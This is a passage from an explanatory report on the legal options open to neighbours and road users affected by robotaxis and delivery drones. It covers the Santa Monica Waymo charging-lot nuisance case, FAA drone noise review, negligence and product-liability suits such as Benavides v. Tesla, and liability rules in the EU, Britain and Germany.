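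A rule that broad could displace much of what the DMV does, including judging whether a car drives safely enough to have a permit. It would change less for Californian cities, because the state has already taken that decision away from them. One national standard could still protect pedestrians better than many weak state ones if it set a demanding test and gave outsiders a way to enforce it. Preemption without such a standard would remove the state's checks without replacing them.

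### Britain's local consent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local bodies a veto that they do not have in California. The Act created permits for passenger services without a driver. If a proposed service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the government can grant a permit only with the consent of each licensing authority whose area it would cover. The licensing authority is Transport for London in London and usually the local council elsewhere in England. Before granting a permit, the government must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities likely to be substantially affected.

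A London cyclist cannot veto a robotaxi service or force a hearing, but she can write to an authority that can refuse consent. The authority can consider her concerns about a junction without first checking whether they fall under one of six permitted grounds. It might also bargain over its consent, as Californian airports can.

The drawback is that the consenting bodies also license taxis and private hire cars, and they hear from those drivers all the time. If San Diego's MTS had held the same power, it could have kept Waymo out because of the trolley tracks or to protect the taxi trade.

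## Neighbours' claims over noise, light and flights

An operator of self-driving cars needs somewhere to charge and clean them, and that place may be near homes. Neighbours can sue for nuisance, and a court may restrict a use of land that interferes too much with life around it. Unlike people suing over an injury, they can do this without a crash having happened.

### What counts as a nuisance

Under California's Civil Code, noise, light and blocked access can be nuisances if they interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is private if it disturbs particular people in the use of their homes or land, and public if it affects a neighbourhood or a considerable number of people at once, so the same beeping can be both.

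A neighbour who sues must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. The court asks whether it would bother an ordinary person, so a claim fails if the noise disturbs only an unusually light sleeper. The court also weighs the harm against the usefulness of the defendant's activity. A robotaxi company that provides a valuable service can therefore still lose, particularly if it could do the noisy part of its work somewhere else or at another hour.

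Owners and tenants can both sue over a private nuisance. A city attorney can sue over a public nuisance on the public's behalf, which spares residents the legal fees. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures her differently from the general public, but a tenant kept awake in her own bedroom can normally meet that condition.

A permit is usually no defence. California's Civil Code protects only what somebody does under the "express authority of a statute", and the state's courts read those words narrowly. A city's permit for a charging lot does not authorise unlimited noise from it. English law is similar. In *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that planning permission does not normally excuse a nuisance.

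An operator that keeps below the legal noise limit can still be liable for nuisance. Inspectors check the limit with a sound meter, but a court deciding a nuisance claim considers the whole effect on the neighbours, including the hour, the repetition, the lights and the traffic. Forty beeps at 3 a.m. may therefore be a nuisance even if each one is within the limit.

A trial can be years away, so the person suing may ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until then. A Californian judge considers how likely she is to win at trial, and whether she would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Cities have an advantage when they enforce ordinances that provide for injunctions. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if the government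 shows a reasonable probability of winning, the judge presumes that the harm to the public is greater. The judge then compares the two sides' harms in detail only if the defendant shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm.

### Two lots and 56 cars

The Santa Monica lots, at 1222 and 1310 Broadway, stand beside apartment buildings. Voltera runs the chargers, which Waymo uses for 56 cars that serve greater Los Angeles.

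Sources disagree about when the lots opened. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* gives January 2025. Waymo's court complaint gives November 2024, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. November is the better date because the company ought to know when it moved in. Fox LA's *Santa Monica residents, citizens group join legal fight against Waymo 'nuisance'* dates the first disruptions to October 2024, but that looks like a mix-up with the month when one witness moved into her apartment. She testified that the lot opened a few months later.

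The city had approved the lots. According to Waymo's suit, the October 2023 permits described 24-hour charging for a ride-hailing company's private fleet of autonomous vehicles. The staff who issued the permits had apparently not told the city's director of transit services. In an email of 11 February 2025 quoted by RetailWire, he wrote that the site had "never come up as a Waymo hub" in regular calls with the company.

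By December 2025, at least 15 people had made more than 40 complaints through the city's 311 service. They described humming cars, clanking manhole covers, flashing lights, workers talking loudly, and up to 85 consecutive beeps from reversing cars. Late at night on 2 November 2025, dozens of Waymos queued the length of an alley. Attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them, and the city worried that an emergency vehicle could not have got through.

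Waymo stopped using one lot overnight from mid-March to mid-April 2025, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo operations persist despite Nov. 26 deadline to end overnight work*. It also banned vacuuming at night, planted bamboo and cypress around the lots, and says it cut the reversing noise by more than 90%. It had to consult federal regulators about the beeping because electric cars must make a warning sound when they reverse. The sound protects pedestrians, particularly blind people, so switching it off would have helped neighbours sleep but put anyone walking behind a car at greater risk.

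The city's case had weak points. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities* reports that city staff had measured the sound and found no breach of the noise ordinance. Waymo's suit also quotes a September 2025 message in which the city acknowledged that noise complaints had subsided.

### From the council vote to the courtroom

On 18 November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to demand an end to overnight operations. The city attorney's office gave the companies until 26 November to agree to close the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., and Waymo let the deadline pass. On 10 December the city offered an alternative list of ten demands, including switching off the cars' external lights while they charged and keeping them from circulating within half a mile of the lots overnight. Waymo sued on 17 December, asking the court to declare its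 operations lawful. The city filed its own suit a week later, asking the court to declare the lots a public nuisance.

The residents took part as witnesses, not parties. Twelve gave sworn declarations, according to The Samohi, Santa Monica High School's student newspaper. Paula Achter, 69, who works from home, said she had changed her sleeping habits and moved to another part of her apartment to work. Victoria Benchuk said the noise woke her autistic five-year-old son two to four nights a week, which had not happened in their previous home. Her comparison is useful evidence because it suggests that the lot, rather than the boy's general sensitivity, caused him to wake.

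In April 2026 the witnesses received subpoenas for their photos, videos and communications about Waymo. Nancy Taylor, who lives beside one of the lots, told The Samohi that she had spent about 16 hours responding to hers. Most of them could not afford a lawyer, and another witness, Dylan Moore, thought Waymo was trying to intimidate them.

Waymo had a legitimate reason to ask some of these questions. It argued that residents had caused much of the congestion by deliberately blocking the cars, and many of the witnesses had belonged to a group chat called the "stacking committee". But The Samohi reports that only one of them was reliably shown to have blocked cars. In its suit, Waymo blamed one resident for about 15% of the reported congestion incidents, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

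The court had scheduled the injunction hearing for 20 March, but Waymo asked for more time to gather evidence. The hearing took place on 22 July.

### Why the judge granted the injunction

On 27 July 2026 Judge Bradley Phillips barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until trial. He found that the city had a reasonable probability of winning because the noise, lights and traffic interfered with residents' comfortable enjoyment of their homes. He rejected Waymo's defences that it had permits, that the sound was within the legal limit, and that the residents were the real nuisance. He accepted that the parties had tried to reduce the disturbance but found they had not eliminated the nuisance (quoted in Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*, 2026).

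On the balance of harm, Waymo argued that it could not offer night rides in Santa Monica without the lots. Phillips found "no competent evidence" of this, because Waymo could use cars it had charged during the day. Waymo had also told him that overnight rides were a very small share of the total, so it would need to set aside only a few charged cars.

Waymo's best argument was about the safety of other outsiders. It said the order might restrict its service during the most dangerous hours on the road, which its research puts between midnight and 4 a.m. If more people then drove drunk or tired, pedestrians would be at greater risk. This argument depends on the order reducing the number of rides. When Waymo asked Phillips to suspend the injunction, it said that thousands of people were already feeling the effects. He refused on 7 August, noting that the request relied mainly on a marketing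 employee whose statement appeared to be hearsay, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026). Waymo was well placed to use its trip records to show how many rides it had lost.

### Eighteen quiet nights

In California an appeal does not automatically suspend an order to stop doing something. Waymo therefore asked the Court of Appeal on 11 August for a writ of supersedeas, an order that pauses a lower court's ruling during an appeal. On 14 August the court granted a temporary stay before the city had filed its opposition. Waymo planned to resume overnight work that evening, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Waymo wins temporary appeal* (2026). In September, after reading both sides' arguments, the court extended the stay until it decides the appeal.

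Some reports have called this a reversal. Hall (2026), in *Waymo Wins Appeal in Santa Monica Charging Facility Case*, wrote that the court had overturned the injunction, but the order he quotes only "stayed" it, and the quoted passage gives no reasons. The trial judge's findings still stand, and the appeal court has not yet decided whether he was right. Residents hear the same noise at night under a stay as they would under a reversal.

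The transit director's email shows that complaints had reached the city by 11 February 2025. From then, residents waited at least 531 days, or more than 17 months, for a court to help them. If they complained as soon as the lots opened in November 2024, they waited about 20 months. The injunction gave them at most 18 quiet nights, from 27 July to 13 August. The only earlier relief was the month in spring 2025 when Waymo voluntarily closed one of the lots overnight.

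Phillips had scheduled a conference for 23 October to review possible improvements to the site. It was to cover Voltera's request for new kerb cuts, which would let cars enter and leave without driving the length of the alley, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Court halts overnight charging operations at Waymo facilities in Santa Monica*. The city had already approved part of the work. Neither the outcome of the conference nor any ruling on the appeal has been widely reported. As far as is publicly known, the stay remains in force and Waymo can use the lots all night.

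The city has meanwhile adopted an emergency zoning ordinance, in July 2026, that limits robotaxi depots to certain commercial areas and bans cleaning and maintenance from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. within 100 feet (30 metres) of residential zones. It still allows cars to come and go for charging all night, according to Santa Monica Next's *Council Briefs*. Waymo can fairly ask why the city went to court to stop something on Broadway that its own rules would allow near homes elsewhere. The city could answer that the narrow alley makes the problem worse on Broadway. A settlement might follow similar lines to the ordinance, with quiet charging at night, cleaning by day, and cars entering from the street.

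Other cities can write such rules before a depot opens, although they don't always want to. In August, Culver City's council declined its staff's request for a 45-day pause on permits, as Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026) reports. The council has since voted for rules on depots.

### Who controls a drone's flight path

A neighbour who objects to delivery drones over her garden has fewer legal options, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls US airspace. Burbank, California, once banned jets from taking off between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1973 in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal*, holding that federal law preempted it. A city can still use zoning to limit where drone companies put their launch sites.

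Neighbours may find it easier to get compensation than a curfew on flights. In *Greater Westchester Homeowners Association v. City of Los Angeles* (1979), the California Supreme Court allowed people living near Los Angeles International Airport to recover damages for distress caused by jet noise from the city, which owned the airport and had chosen to operate it near their homes. A drone company that runs its own launch site is arguably in a similar position, but that is largely untested. British law is stricter with claimants. Under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982, nobody can sue for nuisance merely because an aircraft flies over at a reasonable height and complies with the rules.

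People can object in advance mainly through environmental review. Before approving a company's drone deliveries, the FAA must consider their environmental effects, normally in an environmental assessment, which is shorter than a full impact statement. The agency has published draft assessments for several drone projects and invited comments from anyone. If it finds no significant impact, it can approve the flights. A person with a substantial interest can then ask a federal appeals court to review the decision, generally within 60 days. However, in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies in environmental reviews.

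The FAA's noise threshold makes a finding of significant impact unlikely. The agency averages sound energy over 24 hours, adding 10 decibels to flights between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. It normally treats an increase as significant only if the average reaches at least 65 decibels and has risen by at least 1.5. Suppose each daytime drone flight exposes a garden to as much sound energy as one second at 80 decibels. The average for *N* flights a day is then

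80 + 10 log₁₀ *N* − 49.4,

where 49.4 accounts for spreading the energy over the 86,400 seconds in a day. With 469 flights, the result is about 57 decibels. It would take about 2,700 flights a day to reach 65.

People are annoyed by hearing a drone every couple of minutes, and an average like this hides that repetition. The threshold may be too high even for ordinary aircraft. In a national survey the FAA published in 2021, about two-thirds of people exposed to an average of 65 decibels of aircraft noise were highly annoyed, compared with about 12% in the older research behind the threshold.

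### College Station and Amazon

Amazon began delivering by drone in College Station, Texas, in late 2022, after the city council approved the zoning for its launch site. People living nearby complained about the noise. In 2024 Amazon sought federal approval to use a newer drone and to raise its maximum from 200 flights a day to 469. If it spread those flights evenly between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., a drone would leave about every two minutes and another would return about as often.

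The FAA invited comments on a draft environmental assessment. In July 2024 the mayor, John Nichols, wrote to the agency that residents near the site were concerned about noise, particularly during takeoff and landing, and about the proposed expansion. Amazon was nonetheless flying the newer drone in College Station within months.

The residents still got what they wanted. Amazon told them in 2024 that it was considering other sites, and it stopped delivering from College Station in 2025, when its lease was due to run out. The complaints and the city's opposition probably made renewing the lease less attractive, but Amazon has moved or closed drone sites for other reasons too, so it's hard to say how much they contributed. No regulator ordered Amazon to leave, and the outcome doesn't stop it from opening a similar site beside other homes.

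### A lot and a flight path compared

| | Charging lot | Drone flight path |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides where it goes? | The city, through zoning and permits, within limits set by state law | The FAA, though the city can refuse a launch site |
| Can a city restrict the hours? | Yes, by ordinance or through a nuisance suit | Probably not once the drones are in the air |
| Can a neighbour sue? | Yes, for a private nuisance | Perhaps for damages, but the law on drones is unsettled |
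| Does meeting the noise limit defeat the objection? | Not necessarily | Usually, in the FAA's environmental review |
| What evidence helps? | A diary of disturbances, videos, sworn statements | The same, plus each drone's identity, which its radio signal can reveal |
| What has happened so far? | 18 nights of relief in Santa Monica | Amazon left College Station |

Neighbours of a proposed drone site have the most influence while their council is deciding on the zoning, before anyone has heard the drones. They could ask the council to require a trial flight with sound measurements at the nearest homes, or to approve the site for only a year at first. A company might still challenge either condition, although neither would control the flights. People who live under the route but outside the city don't have this opportunity, because a council they didn't elect approves the launch site.

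## Lawsuits by injured pedestrians and other road users

A pedestrian or cyclist can win compensation from a robotaxi company only if she has been injured and can prove that the company is legally responsible, whereas neighbours can sue over noise that has injured nobody. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they can cover the costs of an injury such as a broken leg, and they let her lawyer demand records she could not get by filing a complaint.

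### Negligence and product defect

After an ordinary crash, people normally sue the other driver for negligence. When they sue a car's manufacturer, they more often claim that the car was defective, according to an overview of crash litigation by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body.

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and harmed her as a result. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on turning traffic law into computer logic, quotes the 1856 English judgment that defined negligence by what a "prudent and reasonable man" would do. Drivers owe a duty to everyone on the road around them, so the dispute is usually about whether the driver was careless. If he ran a red light while reading a text message, a witness and his phone records may be enough to prove that he was.

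An injured pedestrian who brings a product claim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Stanford CIS, the internet law centre at Stanford University, explains that strict liability, unlike negligence, concerns how the product performed rather than how the manufacturer did. A company that tested its car diligently may therefore still have to pay if the car is unreasonably dangerous. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. She can sue even if she didn't buy the product, because the California Supreme Court extended this protection to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969).

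A negligence claim over a driverless car is awkward because nobody was driving. *Mind the Gaps* describes carelessness and inattention as states of mind that only humans can have. The injured pedestrian's lawyer therefore has to look for someone else who was careless, perhaps an engineer who approved a software release, or a remote assistant who gave the car a wrong answer, as in the Austin school bus case. The company holds the evidence against any of them.

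For the product claim, the injured person's lawyer will probably need an expert to show what was wrong with the design, which may be hard because a system that learned to drive from data may have no single faulty line of code. The operator could also argue that strict liability doesn't apply because the doctrine developed for companies that sell products, and it never sold the car, only rides. California courts have applied strict liability to companies that rent products out, so this argument may well fail, but it remains largely untested for robotaxis.

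When a human driver's carelessness leads to an injury, it can be hard to hold the company liable. In July 2026 an arbitrator ordered Uber to pay $40 million to the parents of Emily Normandin-Parker, a 23-year-old passenger who wandered into traffic and died after her driver stopped beside a freeway off-ramp. According to CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026), Uber had argued that a state law classifying its drivers as independent contractors protected it. A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator cannot blame a contractor at the wheel, but the injured person also has no careless driver to identify.

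### The proposal for a "computer driver"

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, who works on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, want legislatures to remove this difficulty. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a new legal category, the "computer driver". If the software drove in a way that would be negligent in a human, the injured person could bring a negligence claim against the company that made the system. The computer driver is a legal fiction, so nobody would sue the car itself or have to decide whether it has a mind.

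*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) includes draft wording for a statute. Under that wording, a court or jury would ask whether the computer driver had matched or exceeded the care expected of an "attentive and unimpaired" human driver in similar circumstances.

In the hypothetical case of the robotaxi that bruised a pedestrian's hip while turning at walking pace, a product claim might require her expert to study how the software tracks people and suggest a better design. Under the proposal, she would instead show that the car hit her while she was on the crosswalk with the right of way, a situation in which a careful human would have waited. The company could still argue that she stepped out without looking, and if the jury agreed, it would reduce her award by her share of the blame.

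In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), a post on his Safe Autonomy blog, Koopman says that product liability would keep its usual role but should not be the only recourse for everyday crashes. The proposal would also preserve the American system in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman fear that without it, replacing the human driver with equipment would shift questions of liability to the federal government.

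*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman) deals with cars that pass control between software and a person. It sets out four modes, from testing to conventional driving, and rules for when responsibility moves from one driver to the other. Under these rules, a court could not find the human at fault during part of a handover, so a company could not escape liability by having its software give up control a second before impact.

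The objection that a machine cannot be careless is the easiest to answer, because courts already judge drivers mostly by their conduct. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, even though she was doing her best. *Mind the Gaps* itself comes close to this position by accepting that people can reasonably expect a machine that replaces a human to be as safe as the human.

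It is harder to say whether a careful human is the right benchmark. After one of its cars hit a child beside a Santa Monica elementary school in January 2026, Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It said its model showed that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026). Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports minor injuries, while the police said there were none.

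Under the proposal, Waymo would presumably use that comparison as its defence, but as reported, it covers what happened after the child came out from behind a tall SUV. The crash happened at 8:31 a.m., with a crossing guard on duty, and a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph. A jury would have to consider the car's speed as well as its braking. The family would also get nothing if a careful human would have done the same, even if a machine with sensors on every side could have avoided the child.

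In 2019 the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, objected on economic grounds to negligence rules for carmakers, arguing that courts may demand more care than is worth its cost or rely on the customs of an industry that is itself behind. Comparing the car with a human driver mostly avoids the second problem, because carmakers don't set that standard. The first problem remains, because jurors know how the crash ended and may find it too easy to say what the car should have done.

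Companies may also object that a fleet that crashes far less often than human drivers should not have to pay for each mistake. Koopman and Widen's argument against relying on averages, which they also make in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), applies here. A woman with thirty years of clean driving still pays if she runs a red light and hits someone. A safer fleet will hit fewer people and so pay less in total, which already rewards safety.

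### Getting hold of the company's evidence

The injured person's lawyer will first write to the company and tell it to preserve everything about the crash. A company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the letter makes it hard to claim that it didn't expect one. California requires companies to keep sensor data for three years after a collision, which is longer than the two years an adult normally has to sue. Children have longer to sue, because the two years don't start until they turn 18. If a six-year-old is injured, the company could lawfully delete the data when she is nine, unless somebody has asked for it or the company expects a claim.

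After filing suit, the lawyer can use discovery, the stage in which each side must answer the other's demands for evidence. She can ask for video, software logs and internal emails, and question engineers under oath. If the company refuses, she can ask the judge to order it to comply and, if it still refuses, to punish it. The harshest sanction is to decide the case against the company. A family whose daughter died in a Tesla asked a Florida court for this sanction, claiming that the company had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). That case did not concern automation, but a robotaxi company could face the same request.

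Discovery does not make the evidence public. The company will usually ask for a protective order, which lets the injured person's lawyers and experts study confidential material but not share it. The next injured person's lawyer may have to gather the same evidence from scratch.

Experts then have to interpret the data. Trial Magazine, a publication for lawyers who represent injured people, describes the experts needed to argue that a carmaker should have fitted collision-avoidance technology. Engineers testify that the technology was feasible, and crash reconstruction and biomechanical experts testify that it would have prevented or reduced the injuries. A statistician may analyse government crash data, and a marketing expert may examine why the company left the technology out.

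Many of these cases settle before a court rules on the technology. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking to avoid conflicts with the human safety driver, who was not paying attention. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, notes that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. The settlement came within two weeks, so no court decided whether disabling the emergency braking made the car defective. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged in San Francisco. In June 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in a 2023 Arizona crash involving its Full Self-Driving driver-assistance system (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving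 Full Self-Driving*). The terms are not public.

Families have good reasons to accept confidential settlements, which bring them money years earlier and remove the risk of losing in court. But the secrecy keeps other road users from learning what the company knew, and lawmakers can protect them only by limiting it. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act tries to do this by forbidding courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard.

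### A cyclist's claim against Waymo

Jenifer Hanki was cycling in a marked bike lane on San Francisco's 7th Street on 16 February 2025 when a passenger opened the rear door of a stopped Waymo in front of her. According to her lawyers, Bay Area Bicycle Law, in *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), she hit the door and flew into a second Waymo that was crossing into the bike lane to drop off passengers. She was seriously injured and left by ambulance. The first car had allegedly stopped at a kerb with no-stopping signs.

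Hanki sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, in June 2025, claiming negligence and a product defect. She says Waymo's "Safe Exit" feature, which is supposed to warn passengers about approaching cyclists, failed to do so. Her lawyers treat this as a sign of a malfunction or design flaw, but they don't explain how they know that the passenger got no alert. The passenger may have ignored one. Waymo's records should show whether the car gave a warning.

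Waymo can argue that the passenger caused the crash, since California law forbids people to open a car door into traffic unless it is safe. That defence is weaker against the claim that the car chose a bad place to stop, and weaker still against Hanki's claim that the second car left her no room to steer clear. Her lawyers also cite as evidence a permit filing, Waymo's passenger safety plan, in which the company told the CPUC that its cars take account of laws on stopping and parking.

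She also claims intentional battery, on the theory that Waymo knew with substantial certainty that its drop-offs would injure cyclists. This will be much harder to prove. Any large taxi company knows that some passenger will eventually open a door into a cyclist, and a court may hesitate to treat that knowledge as intent to injure this particular cyclist. But the claim could help her seek punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, not for ordinary carelessness.

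The case was still active in San Francisco Superior Court in June 2026, 16 months after the crash, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). That is not unusual even for simpler claims. Exlitem, a service that tracks verdicts, describes a suit over a collision with an Uber driver in San Francisco in February 2022. The jury awarded about $156,000 in February 2026, four years after the collision.

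### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest award so far came from a crash in which a human was driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV, so they were outsiders to the Tesla, as pedestrians would be.

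Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which opposes them, they argued that the car was defective because Tesla could have stopped Autopilot from working on that kind of road, used a camera to check that McGee was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane, but did none of these. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

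Tesla blamed McGee, who overrode the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The Chamber, a business federation supporting Tesla, adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. This matters because Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the company made the product.

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to the electric vehicle news site Electrek (2026).

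The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had hidden or lost data and video from the seconds before the crash (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*). A forensic expert they hired recovered data that Tesla had said it did not have, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Marquette University Law School's blog post *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* suggests that the jury may have awarded punitive damages partly because of the missing data and partly because Tesla had overstated what Autopilot could do.

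In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it. She left both the compensatory and punitive damages in place (Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The cut would leave about $129 million in punitive damages and $172 million overall.

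The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal appears to be pending, more than seven and a half years after the crash.

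Some of this carries over to driverless cars. The argument that a company should keep its system off roads the system cannot handle fits a robotaxi at least as well, such as one that drives into a freeway construction closure. An operator that exaggerates its safety or misplaces its data could also face punitive damages. The argument about monitoring the driver's attention does not apply to a car with no driver.

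The division of fault would change most, because a robotaxi company would have nobody in the position of McGee, who took two-thirds of the blame. The company could still blame other road users, as Cruise could blame the human driver who hit the pedestrian first. In California, that would reduce what the company owed for pain and suffering, but any defendant at fault can be required to pay all of the victim's medical bills and lost earnings. A jury's verdict decides only the case in front of it, so it isn't binding precedent. If the Eleventh Circuit rules on Florida's defect tests, its reasoning will have more influence on later cases.

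### Why minor injuries rarely reach court

American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award and get no fee if they lose. Consumer Watchdog reports that they often invest years of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars in a case. In an invented example with much lower costs, two pedestrians each have a 60% chance of proving a product defect. Their lawyers would take one-third of the award, and each case needs $40,000 of expert work.

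| | Minor injury | Severe injury |
|---|---:|---:|
| Award if she wins | $15,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Lawyer's one-third | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expert costs | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Left for her if she wins | −$30,000 | $1,960,000 |
| Average award at a 60% chance, minus expert costs | −$31,000 | $1,760,000 |

The woman with the minor injury loses money even if she wins. The average award covers the experts only once the injury is worth about $67,000 (40,000 ÷ 0.6), and that leaves nothing for the lawyer's time. The award for a near miss is close to zero, so the loss is about $40,000. California allows claims for serious emotional distress in narrow circumstances, but a parent who was badly frightened would struggle to find a lawyer willing to take the case.

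Minor claims are slightly less hopeless than this calculation suggests. The company would have to pay its own experts too, so it may prefer to offer $15,000 when its car was plainly at fault. The pedestrian could also go to small claims court, where an individual in California can ask for up to $12,500 without a lawyer. She would give up $2,500 and have no access to discovery, so this works only if a photograph or a witness can prove her case.

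The computer driver proposal would help most in this range. If she needed to prove only that the car drove worse than a careful human, and could prove it with $5,000 of expert work, the average result of the minor claim would rise from a loss of $31,000 to a gain of $4,000. A lawyer still might not take the case, but her settlement demand would be much more credible.

### The EU's new product liability rules

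The European Union has kept product liability claims and made them easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a company that supplies a defective driving system or software agent can be liable for it.

The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply with the order, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

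In very technical cases, the court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi might show that the car turned into her on a clear day for no visible reason, and leave the company to explain why. Much will depend on what national courts consider "excessive".

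The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so someone diagnosed with trauma after a near miss could have a claim, but someone who was only frightened would not. People can also claim for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If a software agent wiped a stranger's family photos, she could have a claim, but a leak of her health records would not by itself qualify.

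Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Cars in service before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such disclosure rule, unless a later software update is substantial enough for them to count as new products. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease negligence claims involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

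### Britain's insurers and Germany's keepers

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect, so they avoid most disputes about its software. The insurer can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame, and can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

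This makes a company whose business is handling such claims pay for the $40,000 of expert work, and it can spread the cost over many claims. But the rule covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving, and the full authorisation scheme has not started. Until it does, someone hit by a pilot vehicle outside the rule would need an ordinary negligence claim. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) explain in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* that the claimant must prove that the driver owed her a duty of care, which is rarely in dispute. With nobody in the driving seat, she would first have to establish who the driver was.

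German law already has a similar rule for every ordinary car. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper must pay if the vehicle's operation injures somebody. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle for its own purposes, which for a robotaxi would normally be the operator. The keeper is exempt only if force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, caused the injury. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

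The rule can apply even without contact, so a cyclist who breaks her wrist swerving to avoid a robotaxi may have a claim. Her own carelessness can reduce the payment, but a child under ten is generally not held responsible for contributing to a crash with a motor vehicle. Strict liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million when an autonomous driving function causes the accident, twice the normal limit. To get more, victims have to prove fault or a product defect.

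A pedestrian with a bruised hip is much better off with this rule in Hamburg than with a product claim in San Francisco, although German courts award less for pain and suffering and do not award punitive damages. But she learns less about why the car hit her. She can win without knowing the cause, so her lawyer has little reason to ask for the software logs, and the company may pay without explaining anything. If the car has a fault that will injure other people, the insurer or the vehicle authorities have to find it.

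## What passengers can do

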